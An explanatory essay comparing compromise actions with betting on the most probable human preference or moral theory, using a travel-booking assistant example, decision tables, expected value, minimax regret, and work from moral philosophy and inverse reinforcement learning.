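# Compromise actions versus betting on the most probable human preference

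## The choice and a worked example

An agent often does not know what the person it acts for wants, or which moral view is correct. It can list the possible answers and judge how likely each one is, but it still has to choose one action. It can act on the most likely answer and risk being badly wrong, or it can look for a compromise action, one that is not the best under any of the answers but is fairly good under all of them. Statisticians, economists and moral philosophers have studied versions of this choice, and people who build AI assistants now face it in practice.

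Travel planning is a common test case for such assistants. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models planned trips for simulated users who began with a vague request and revealed their wishes only in hints. Models from mid-2025 met all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time on average, and even the most advanced ones drew out fewer than 30% of those wishes by asking. Stronger models have since replaced them, but researchers still work on the problem. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), an agent revises a travel specification for a user whose preferences are fixed but hidden from it. The agent may submit its revision immediately, ask the user questions, or show one or two itineraries and wait for feedback. The example below leaves out the questions and trial itineraries to isolate the decision.

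### The decision table

A decision of this sort has four parts. A hypothesis is one possible account of what the person wants or which values are right. The credence in a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives it. The action set contains all the agent's options, and the agent must take exactly one. The payoff is a number for how good an action is if a given hypothesis is true.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets up the general problem in much the same way, with a set of choices, a set of possible states of the world, and a welfare function that assigns a number to each pair of choice and state. Manski's planner must specify which states are possible, but probabilities are optional, and some decision rules don't use them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, replace states of the world with moral theories and call the payoff choiceworthiness,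 meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

In the holiday example, an assistant has to book a non-refundable trip for someone it cannot reach. Its credence is 0.6 that the person wants nature and 0.4 that they want a city. Three places are free:

| Action | Payoff if the person wants nature (credence 0.6) | Payoff if the person wants a city (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain cabin | 10 | 0 |
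| City flat | 0 | 10 |
| Small town near the hills | m | m |

The town has some trails and some restaurants, so it would suit either kind of traveller moderately well, and m measures how well. At m = 10, the town would be as good as the cabin for a nature lover and as good as the flat for a city lover, so there would be nothing to decide. At m = 0, there would be no reason to go there.

Before averaging the scores, we need to define what they mean, and one standard way is to use gambles. Suppose the person wants nature. A score of 7 for the town then means that this person would be equally happy with the town and with a lottery offering a 70% chance of the cabin and a 30% chance of the flat. MacAskill and colleagues use the same method to interpret differences in choiceworthiness within a single moral theory. This method sets the scale only within one column of the table. Using 10 as the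 top score in both columns also assumes that getting the right trip rather than the wrong one matters as much to the person if they turn out to love cities as if they turn out to love nature. That seems reasonable for one traveller and one holiday, but the equivalent assumption about rival moral views is much harder to defend.

### Three rules, two versions of the town

Betting means choosing the option that is best under the most probable hypothesis. The person more probably wants nature, and the cabin is the best trip for a nature lover, so an assistant that bets books the cabin. The town's score, m, does not affect this choice as long as it is below 10.

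Expected value is the average of an action's payoffs across the hypotheses, weighted by credence. Writing p(h) for the credence in hypothesis h and u(a, h) for the payoff of action a if h is true:

EV(a) = Σ p(h) × u(a, h), summed over all hypotheses h

The cabin has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the flat has an expected value of 4. The town has an expected value of m, since it is worth m either way. An assistant that maximises expected value therefore books the town if m is above 6 and the cabin if m is below 6.

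Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing which hypothesis is true. It is the payoff of the best available action under a hypothesis, minus the payoff of the action taken:

R(a, h) = max u(b, h) − u(a, h), with the maximum over all available actions b

Each action has one regret for each hypothesis. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. It does not use credences.

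| Action | Expected value | Regret if nature | Regret if city | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Flat | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Town, m = 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Town, m = 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When m = 7, betting leads to the cabin. Expected value leads to the town, by 7 to 6, and so does minimax regret, because the town's largest regret is 3 and the cabin's is 10. If the town is a little duller, so that m = 5.5, betting still leads to the cabin, and expected value now does too, by 6 to 5.5. Minimax regret still leads to the town, with a largest regret of 4.5 against 10. Maximin, which picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest, also leads to the town in both cases, because each of the other two trips can have a payoff of zero.

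Credences matter as much as m does. At m = 7, the town has the highest expected value for any credence in nature between 0.3 and 0.7. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) has a similar table, with payoffs of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two moral theories. Its rule, which treats the theories like parties to a negotiation, selects the middle option over the same range. Outside that range, one of the extremes has the highest expected value. If the assistant were 95% sure of nature, the cabin would have an expected value of 9.5 against the town's 7, but minimax regret would still select the town.

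### The Pareto frontier

An agent can rule out some actions before applying any of these rules. An action lies on the Pareto frontier if no other available action is at least as good under every hypothesis and strictly better under at least one. Manski calls an action that fails this test weakly dominated, and regards the advice to avoid such actions as almost universally accepted.

A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows the test at work. Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, with these payoffs:

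| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of an infectious disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine project is not on the frontier, because the leaflets match it in one column and beat it in the other. The other three options are on the frontier, and choosing among them requires a further principle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among those three just as he would have if the migraine application had never arrived.

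In the holiday example, if the cabin, the flat and the town are the only options, all three lie on the frontier for any m strictly between 0 and 10. If the assistant may also toss a fair coin between the cabin and the flat, it has a fourth option worth 5 on average under either hypothesis. A town with m = 4 is then no longer on the frontier, but a town with m = 5.5 still is, which is why the duller version of the example uses 5.5 rather than a lower value.

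Manski holds that once the dominated options are gone, there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. The rules differ in which point on the frontier they select.

### Compromise and best in expectation

At m = 7, the assistant that maximises expected value books the town, which is the compromise trip, only because 7 is more than 6. It would drop the town if the score fell below 6. An assistant that wants an acceptable result whatever the person turns out to want makes the same booking for a different reason, which still applies at m = 5.5.

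The two ideas can also come apart where the action set contains no compromise at all. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, has a character called Devon choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives Devon a credence of 0.75 that the experiences of fish have no moral weight and 0.25 that they have some. The payoffs are:

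| Action | Fish count (credence 0.25) | Fish do not count (credence 0.75) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 | −15 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Devon chooses the fish if he bets on the most probable preference and the tofu if he maximizes expected value. The tofu is the best option under the less probable hypothesis, not a compromise between the two. Choosing it is still a hedge, because Devon gives up 5 points under the more probable hypothesis to avoid losing 95 under the less probable one. So an agent can hedge without a compromise action. It can also have a compromise action available and do better on average by not taking it, as with the duller town.

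That leaves three positions. The first is to bet on the most probable preference. The second is to maximise expected value, which sometimes means choosing the compromise. The third values an acceptable outcome under every hypothesis for its own sake, and minimax regret and maximin are attempts to state this position precisely.

Betting closely resembles a widespread practice in applied statistics that Manski calls as-if optimization, in which an analyst fits a model, takes the single best estimate, and makes the decision that would be ideal if the estimate were accurate. Manski doesn't reject the practice outright, but he asks analysts to judge it by how it performs across all the states they consider possible. By that standard, an evaluation of the assistant's decision to book the cabin must count the zero in the city column.

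Expected value and the worst-case rules disagree about how much the zero should count. At m = 5.5, choosing the town lowers the expected payoff by half a point and removes a 40% chance of a wasted holiday. Some people will find that a good trade. A defender of expected value can reply that if a wasted holiday is really so bad, its payoff should be lower than 0. If the cabin's 0 is replaced with −20, its expected value falls to −2, and the averaging assistant books the town without any special concern for worst cases. A fair part of the apparent disagreement between the two positions, though probably not all of it, may come from carelessly chosen payoffs.

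### One person's wishes, moral uncertainty, and many people

The same kind of table can represent three different situations: the agent may not know what one person wants, it may not know what is right, or it may serve many people and know that they want different things.

What one traveller wants is an empirical question. The traveller usually knows the answer, and in other circumstances the assistant could have asked. Moral uncertainty can remain even when all the empirical facts are known. MacAskill and colleagues show how the two kinds of uncertainty are alike with a pair of cases about a doctor, Susan. In the first, she has three drugs and a patient who is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Two of the drugs each cure one disease completely but kill a patient who has the other, and the third almost cures both. In the second, the medical facts are certain. Susan has one vial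 and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee, and she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. The whole vial would bring the woman to a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, and splitting it would bring each of them to 49. If only the woman's welfare counts, the payoffs are 50 for treating her, 49 for splitting the vial and 0 for treating the chimpanzee. If both count equally, the payoffs are 50, 98 and 100.

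Splitting has the highest expected value, 73.5 against 50 for either alternative, and its largest regret is 2. The authors think Susan would be reckless to pick an extreme in either case, even though she knows the middle option is not the best. They conclude that people should treat the two sorts of uncertainty alike where the payoffs allow it.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the analogy because they doubt that a person's moral credences change what they ought to do in the way that ignorance of medical facts can. Weatherson objects partly on grounds of motive. He argues that a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, and that there is something fetishistic about caring for rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person can care about both. Whoever is right, the objection doesn't apply to the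 travel assistant, since it isn't odd for an assistant to care whether its client gets the holiday they want. The moral case also differs because some moral theories rank acts without defining how much better one is than another, which leaves no payoffs to average.

The boundary between empirical and moral questions is a little blurred. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realisation. She can choose a life with very nearly the maximum of both. Only her own good is at stake, but asking her which she prefers would not help, because she is unsure herself.

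When the agent serves many people, the 0.6 and the 0.4 are shares of a population rather than credences. Suppose the assistant must book one destination for a coach party of 100, of whom 60 want nature and 40 want a city. At m = 5.5 the cabin yields 600 points in total and the town 550, so the averages are the same as for the single traveller. But choosing the cabin now gives 40 people nothing so that 60 others can have what they want, whereas the single traveller who risked a zero was also the one who could gain the 10.

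Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argue that this difference changes what a decision-maker may do. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Albert and Bob, with the same visual impairment, which puts each of them at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is excellent sight. A stranger can let natural events run their course or intervene to keep both children at 0.8. In one version, Albert has an even chance of rising to 1 or losing some amount no greater than 0.2, and Bob is unaffected. In the other, Bob has the chance of the gain and Albert bears the risk of the loss. The expected totals are identical, so a utilitarian must treat the two versions alike. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey say that a stranger may let Albert risk some losses for his own possible gain that the stranger may not let him risk for Bob's.

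Philosophers disagree about which theories can accommodate this point. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), a reply to an earlier paper by Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve, argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. For the coach party, at any rate, the case for the town looks stronger than it did for the lone traveller. The argument does not transfer neatly to moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues make extensive use of treating theories as voters weighted by credence, but losing a vote does not make a theory worse off in the way that a miserable holiday makes a traveller worse off.

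Developers can easily mistake a divided population for an undecided person. They commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers without tracking who chose what. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that when a system cannot tell which type of user it is serving, it needs a single policy that can serve all of them, even though their preferences still differ.

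Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous either-or choices cannot reveal which situation the agent is in. Suppose the travel assistant took its 0.6 from a record in which 60% of past answers favoured nature over a city. On their model, at least three populations fit that record exactly. Every traveller might waver, choosing nature six times out of ten. Alternatively, 60% of travellers might always choose nature and 40% always a city. Or people might have no preference 80% of the time and choose at random because they must answer, and actually prefer nature the other 20% of the time.

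Asking the same people twice identifies the population with fixed tastes. Two answers from different travellers disagree 48% of the time in all three populations, but two answers from the same traveller never disagree if tastes are fixed. Telling wavering apart from indifference requires a form with a "no preference" box. The remedy is to average out the noise if people waver, to tailor the trip to the person if tastes are fixed, and to ask more or hold off if there is no clear preference. The last possibility undermines the table for the assistant with one trip to book, because a traveller with no preference between nature and cities would not score the cabin at 10 and the flat at 0.

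## Acting on the most probable hypothesis

An assistant that books the cabin because the traveller more probably wants nature follows a rule that moral philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, as Gustafsson (2022) defines it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, an option is acceptable if and only if some moral theory permits it and the agent has no more credence in any other theory than in that one. Many people already behave this way when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what a Kantian or utilitarian should.

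My Favourite Option is a close relative that compares options instead of theories. The agent chooses the option that is most probably right:

score(a) = Σ p(h), summed over the hypotheses h under which a is the best option

In the holiday example, both rules select the cabin. They can differ when there are three or more hypotheses. If the credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the same option is best under only the last two, My Favourite Option selects that option, while My Favourite Theory selects the option that is best under the first.

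### The engineering version

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, which scores each situation and action by how much the person values it. Infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour, including one that scores everything equally. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward function R given the behaviour X is proportional to P(X | R) × P(R), where P(X | R) measures how well R explains the behaviour and P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the most probable R, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and plan as if it were correct. They prove that five earlier methods, one of them in simplified form, are equivalent to MAP estimation with different choices of P(X | R) and P(R).

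They argue against planning for the average of all the candidate reward functions, weighted by probability. If the agent will learn nothing more, planning for that average is the same as maximising expected value, so their argument directly compares two of the positions from the first section. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always goes to the left end. The right end is worth 1, the left end 0.1 and the rest nothing, and the best policy is to keep trying to move right. A program is given the best action in every state and must infer the values of the two ends. The most probable reward function leads to the correct policy, but the average leads to one that stays at the left end once it gets there.

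Choi and Kim also tested both methods on simulated grids. With the correct prior, the MAP estimate lost less value in all four settings for which they report both results. With a uniform prior, it lost less in three of the four.

This is some evidence for betting, but the example depends on the credences. Linear inequalities define the set of reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal, so an average taken only within that set would stay within it. The average falls outside the set because the model allows for mistakes by the person, and so gives some weight to reward functions under which the behaviour was not optimal. If those weights are reasonable, the policy based on the average has the highest expected value; otherwise, the credences need to be corrected.

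Developers of language models often settle on one estimate too, when they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), standard training yields a single setting of the parameters and no measure of uncertainty about it. The resulting reward function can still predict that 60% of people will prefer one answer, but that figure leaves out the chance that the function itself is wrong. The paper's method estimates this uncertainty after training, using only a final layer of about 512 parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares models that put upper and lower bounds on each reward.

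### The case for betting

Gracely (1996), in *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories*, considers an action that the most plausible ethical system mildly supports and a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely argues that the two systems describe ethics in such different terms that nobody can validly compare the mild support with the strong condemnation, and that the agent should therefore act on the most plausible system.

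That conclusion needs another step, because an agent without a common scale could still do something other than follow its favourite theory. Gustafsson provides it for the simplest case, with two options and two theories that disagree about which is better. Without a common scale, the only remaining difference is that one theory is slightly more credible, and it is hard to see why a conscientious person would follow the other. The argument is weaker with more options, because a rule can then use how each theory ranks them without comparing scales. For example, a nature lover and a city lover both rank the town second of three.

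Betting also prevents tiny credences in theories with enormous stakes from taking over the decision, as they can when an agent maximises expected value.

A further argument is that betting keeps conduct coherent. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman made this case in their 2014 article *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. My Favourite Option shows what they wanted to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, that rule can favour one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Suppose an assistant has these credences about a traveller:

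| Credence | Best trip | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Coast | Hills | City |
| 0.33 | Hills | City | Coast |
| 0.33 | City | Coast | Hills |

The assistant has booked a trip to the coast, and an agent offers to change it to the city for one euro. The city is better with probability 0.66, so the assistant pays. It pays another euro to switch to the hills, which are better than the city with probability 0.67, and a third to switch back to the coast, which is better than the hills with probability 0.67. The traveller now has the original trip and three euros less, which is worse under every hypothesis. Philosophers call this a value pump. An assistant that follows My Favourite Theory looks only at the first row and refuses the first offer. It is vulnerable to a value pump only if its favourite theory is, and Gustafsson thinks that the favourite theory is then to blame.

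### Ignoring the stakes

The most familiar objection to betting is that it ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an action that would benefit a human very slightly but massively harm animals of some species. The agent has 49% credence that those animals matter morally. An agent that bets takes the action if the most probable theory recommends it. Suppose the benefit is worth 1 and the harm −100. The expected value of the action is then 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100, or about −48. My Favourite Option has the same problem, since it also counts only the probability that an action is right.

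Defenders reply that comparing the figures 1 and −100 requires a common scale, which they deny exists. Gustafsson illustrates the difficulty with total and average utilitarianism. If each of eight billion people gains one unit of welfare, the total rises by eight billion and the average by one. Treating a unit of average welfare as equal to a unit of total welfare would leave average utilitarianism with almost no influence, and any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

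This reply doesn't apply to the travel assistant, whose payoffs already share a scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that even for moral theories, one notion of stakes needs no common scale. The same choice can be trivial under one theory and momentous under another, compared with a typical choice under each. A defender of betting can fairly ask which choices count as typical, but an agent that bets ignores this information about stakes even when the answer is clear.

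### Counting the hypotheses

Suppose the assistant notices that people want nature for different reasons. It replaces its nature hypothesis, at 0.6, with two hypotheses at 0.3 each: the traveller wants to walk, or the traveller wants to watch birds. The cabin is still worth 10 under both. The most probable single hypothesis is now the city, at 0.4, so an assistant following My Favourite Theory chooses the flat, even though it has learned nothing new about the traveller. The cabin's expected value is still 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the requirement that splitting a theory into identical copies should make no difference clone independence. They regard My Favourite Theory's failure to meet this requirement as one of its main problems.

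My Favourite Option passes this test. The cabin is best with probability 0.6, however many hypotheses share that 0.6. But the rule is sensitive to how the agent divides up its options. Suppose "the cabin" turns out to mean two cabins, one near the trails and one near a bird reserve, and the town is the duller version:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Trail cabin | Reserve cabin | Town | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
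| Nature, to walk | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Nature, to watch birds | 0.3 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| City | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |

Each cabin now has a 0.3 probability of being the best option and the flat has a 0.4 probability, so My Favourite Option leads to choosing the flat. Yet each cabin has an expected value of 5.7, compared with 5.5 for the town and 4 for the flat.

MAP estimation has a similar weakness. When rewards vary continuously, the estimate is the peak of a probability density, and measuring the same quantity on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, can move that peak. A tall, narrow peak can also contain much less probability than a lower, broader one nearby.

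Gustafsson and Torpman answer the counting problem by proposing that an agent should treat two theories as versions of one theory if and only if it is certain that it will never face a situation in which they recommend different things. With one cabin and one trip to book, the walking and birdwatching hypotheses merge, and the assistant books the cabin after all. If it might some day have to choose between a walking tour and a birdwatching tour, the hypotheses stay separate and it books the flat today. It seems odd for today's booking to depend on whether that later choice might arise.

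William MacAskill makes this point with a moral example. Suppose someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but doesn't know how much more. They have 1% credence in each of 98 versions of the view and 2% in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then the most probable theory, so acting on the most probable theory means following it even where all 98 versions recommend the opposite.

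Gustafsson replies that the example relies on one of two ideas. The first is that people should avoid what is almost certainly wrong. He says this is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and also leads to value pumps. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. If so, there must be a sensible way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. But the obvious reason to group these versions is that they recommend the same option, and grouping on that basis turns My Favourite Theory back into My Favourite Option.

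Christian Tarsney has proposed a different grouping. The agent groups theories whose content allows comparison, combines the verdicts within each group, and follows the most credible group. This may solve the prioritarian case, but only by bringing back some of the comparisons that betting was meant to avoid.

### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson later rejected the rule he had helped to defend. His argument concerns an agent that expects to learn something before it acts. The agent starts with credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. It knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Once it finds out, its credence in that theory will rise, say to 0.6. The news also determines which choice it will face:

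| News and action | Payoff if T1 is true | Payoff if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| News favours T1, go up | 5 | 1 |
| News favours T1, go down | 4 | 4 |
| News favours T2, go up | 1 | 5 |
| News favours T2, go down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that follows My Favourite Theory goes up whatever the news. If the news favours T1, then T1 is the agent's favourite theory, and the agent goes up because 5 is more than 4. The same reasoning applies if the news favours T2.

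Now evaluate that plan before the news arrives, on the supposition that T1 is true. The probability that the news will favour T1 is then:

P(news for T1 | T1) = P(T1 | news for T1) × P(news for T1) / P(T1) = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6

Always going up therefore has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if T1 is true, while always going down has a payoff of 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T2 is true. So the agent knows in advance that its plan is worse in expectation than always going down, whichever theory is correct. If the news raises the credence by ε instead of 0.1, always going up has an expected payoff of 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 for any ε below 1/4. The argument compares payoffs only within each theory, so it holds even without a common scale between them.

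Going down is a compromise action, much like booking the town in the holiday example. Suppose the assistant starts at 50–50 between nature and the city, and expects a hint that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. If it bets, it will book the cabin after a hint towards nature and the flat after a hint towards the city. The hint points the right way 60% of the time, so betting has an expected payoff of 6 whichever the traveller wants. If the town's payoff m is 7, always booking the town is better under both hypotheses. If m is 5.5, it is worse under both, and the argument gives the assistant no reason to stop betting.

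The options stay the same whatever the hint in the holiday version, but they depend on the news in Gustafsson's case. He admits that this may seem unrealistic, so he gives a longer version in which a separate random event determines the choice. In that version, betting is worth 5 + 3ε under either theory and always taking the safe option is worth 6, so betting is worse for any ε below 1/3.

A defender of My Favourite Theory could have the agent choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. Under either theory, T1 or T2, the best plan is to go up only if the news favours that theory. Neither permits the bad plan of always going up, so the agent avoids it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to ignore moral evidence it received after choosing the plan, and that nothing makes the starting point special.

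One could also reply that the probability of each kind of news should stay at 0.5 whichever theory we suppose to be true. This doesn't help the case for betting, because betting's expected payoff then falls to 3. Gustafsson also shows that this way of calculating would count against maximising expected value, even when theories share a scale.

The argument applies to several other rules. Under My Favourite Option, the agent also chooses up both times. The same is true of the Borda rule, which scores an option under each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, then weights the scores by credence. Two methods that rescale the theories before averaging also fail. One equalises the gap between the best and worst available options, and the other equalises the variance of the payoffs. With only two options, either method gives both theories the same gap between up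 and down, so the agent always follows the more credible theory.

The Borda rule and the first rescaling method can avoid this problem if they take account of every plan available at the start, but the agent's choice then depends on options it can no longer reach. Gustafsson concludes that no rule can avoid both problems without comparing payoffs across theories.

Maximising expected value avoids both, provided the agent keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout. The expected value of a plan is a weighted sum of its expected payoffs under each theory, and a plan that is worse under every theory can't have the larger sum. This is true even if the exchange rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson therefore thinks that maximising expected value might still be the best approach. He also leaves open whether it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories, though he admits that this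 isn't much help to people who are uncertain.

In each of these cases the agent makes only one choice, and it follows the theory it finds most credible. Some people may not mind that a different plan looked better beforehand. A developer setting a rule for an assistant that will book thousands of trips based on weak hints would find that view harder to take, because the developer is choosing the plan.

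### When betting is a harmless shortcut

Betting often leads to the same action as maximising expected value. Let p be the credence in the most probable hypothesis, and compare its best option with some alternative. Let G be the amount by which the favourite's option is better if that hypothesis is true, and L the average amount by which it is worse if the hypothesis is false. Betting maximises expected value if, for every alternative:

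p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L

In other words, the odds in favour of the hypothesis must be at least L to G. For the cabin against the town at m = 7, G is 3 and L is 7, so the threshold is 0.7, as in the first section. At m = 5.5, the assistant needs a credence of only 0.55 in the nature hypothesis, and it has 0.6. Devon had 5 to gain from the fish curry and 95 to lose, so he would have needed a credence of 0.95 that fish don't count, but he had only 0.75.

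Betting on the most probable hypothesis is safe when it is much more probable than the rest and the stakes are similar under all of them. With only two hypotheses, two options and equal stakes, any credence above one half is enough. Splitting the leading hypothesis into several versions also causes no problem if they all recommend the same option and the agent adds their credences together before comparing them with the alternatives.

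Acting on the most probable hypothesis can save a lot of computation, since the agent needs only one reward function. Choi and Kim's grid tests include no results for the averaging method on the problems with the most parameters. Low-compute methods of estimating uncertainty after training have reduced this advantage.

All this assumes that the agent must act on what it already knows. If it can consult the person, relying on a single estimate may keep it from doing so when it should. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves, for its model of a robot assisting a human, that a robot with no representation of uncertainty never defers to the human. In simulations with 30 noisy comparisons of the human's preferences, three ways of representing the uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions. The paper concludes that even an approximate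 representation is better than none.

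## Maximising expected value

An agent can take the action with the highest expected value instead of betting on the most probable preference. When the uncertainty is over moral theories, philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of it as their default rule for moral uncertainty, and depart from it only where the probability-weighted average is not well defined.

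Maximising expected value often leads to a compromise, because an action that does fairly well under every hypothesis can have a higher average value than one that does perfectly under one hypothesis and terribly under another. The formula gives no extra weight to compromise itself.

### Miners and drugs

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a rescue. Flood water has trapped ten miners, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies. Shaffer retells the case with the two shafts equally likely, which gives these figures:

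| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should clearly block neither shaft, but that option isn't the best under either hypothesis. My Favourite Option therefore gives it a score of zero, and betting on the more probable hypothesis would never lead the rescuers to choose it. Blocking A would save more miners on average only if the rescuers were more than 90% sure that the miners were in A.

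A tempting argument against leaving both shafts open is flawed as a guide to decisions because it includes only the best action under each hypothesis and omits what the same action would do under the other. The argument is that if the miners are in A, the rescuers should block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers should block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, the rescuers should block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane are interested in what this puzzle implies about the logic of "if" and "ought".

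Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, uses a medical case with the same structure. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. One will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the drug that gives partial relief, although she knows that one of the others would be better. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −1,000. Even if she were 99% sure which drug was the cure, prescribing it would have an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, which is less than the 90 for partial relief.

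In the mine example, the compromise secures 90% of the best possible payoff under each hypothesis. In the holiday example, the small town secures m out of 10. When a wrong guess is worth nothing, such a compromise has a higher expected value than betting on the most probable hypothesis if the share it secures is greater than the credence in that hypothesis. The assistant's credence that the human prefers nature is 0.6, so the town has the higher expected value when m is greater than 6.

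To calculate expected value, the agent needs credences and payoffs. Feldman, who also discusses Jackson's case, doubts that utilitarians can make their theory more practical by switching from actual to expected utility.

### Planning for the mean reward

A program that infers someone's wishes from their behaviour may have to consider thousands of reward functions. To find the plan with the highest expected value, it can average these functions, weighting each by its credence, and find the best plan for the average. This is much easier than evaluating every possible plan under every function, and Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that it gives the same result.

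The proof is short. A policy π specifies an action for every state the program might be in. Let w(s, π) be the expected number of visits to state s under that policy, with later visits counting for less. If R(s) is the reward in state s, the value of the policy is:

V(π, R) = Σ w(s, π) × R(s), summed over all states s

The number of visits depends on the policy and the environment, but not on what the person wants. Averaging over reward functions therefore changes only the last term:

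E[V(π, R)] = Σ w(s, π) × E[R(s)] = V(π, E[R])

The left-hand side is the policy's expected value and the right-hand side is its value under the mean reward function, so the same policy maximises both. In the holiday example, the mean reward is 6 for the cabin, 4 for the flat and m for the town, so planning for the mean reward means choosing the town when m is above 6. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for a family of ways to combine losses across starting states. This argument proves it for the simplest one, which is to add the losses.

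*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same result in terms of regret. The policy that is best for the mean reward has the lowest Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the hypotheses by credence. At m = 7, the cabin has an average regret of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and an expected value of 6, while the town has an average regret of 3 and an expected value of 7. The two figures add up to 10 for either trip because the average payoff of the best trip under each hypothesis is 10, whatever the assistant books. Minimax regret can give a different answer because it uses each action's largest regret instead of its average.

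The theorem assumes that the program will learn nothing more about the reward. If it could learn more, a good plan might include gathering that information.

The mean reward function may not match anyone's preferences. In the holiday example, no traveller scores the cabin at 6 and the flat at 4. These figures summarise the assistant's uncertainty so that it can book a trip, and they would be a poor guess at the traveller's actual preferences. Acting on the most probable reward function, by contrast, means guessing that the traveller scores the cabin at 10 and the flat at 0.

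Ramachandran and Amir think the mean is more representative than the most probable reward function when the credences have several peaks. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly goes to three places, and a high reward at any one of them would explain this behaviour. The most probable reward function might place all the value on one place, whereas the mean gives some value to each. If the credences form a single narrow peak, the mean and the most probable reward function are nearly the same, and the plans based on them usually are too.

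Choi and Kim objected that the mean can lead to a policy inconsistent with the behaviour the program has observed. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the rescuers should leave both shafts open when they don't know where the miners are, even though nobody who did know would do that.

The experimental results are mixed. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect demonstrators, one that had not quite finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method lost much less value than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the earlier algorithm is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function, under a particular prior, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. Because the simulated demonstrators were not optimal,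 the experiment only approximately compared using the mean reward with using the most probable one.

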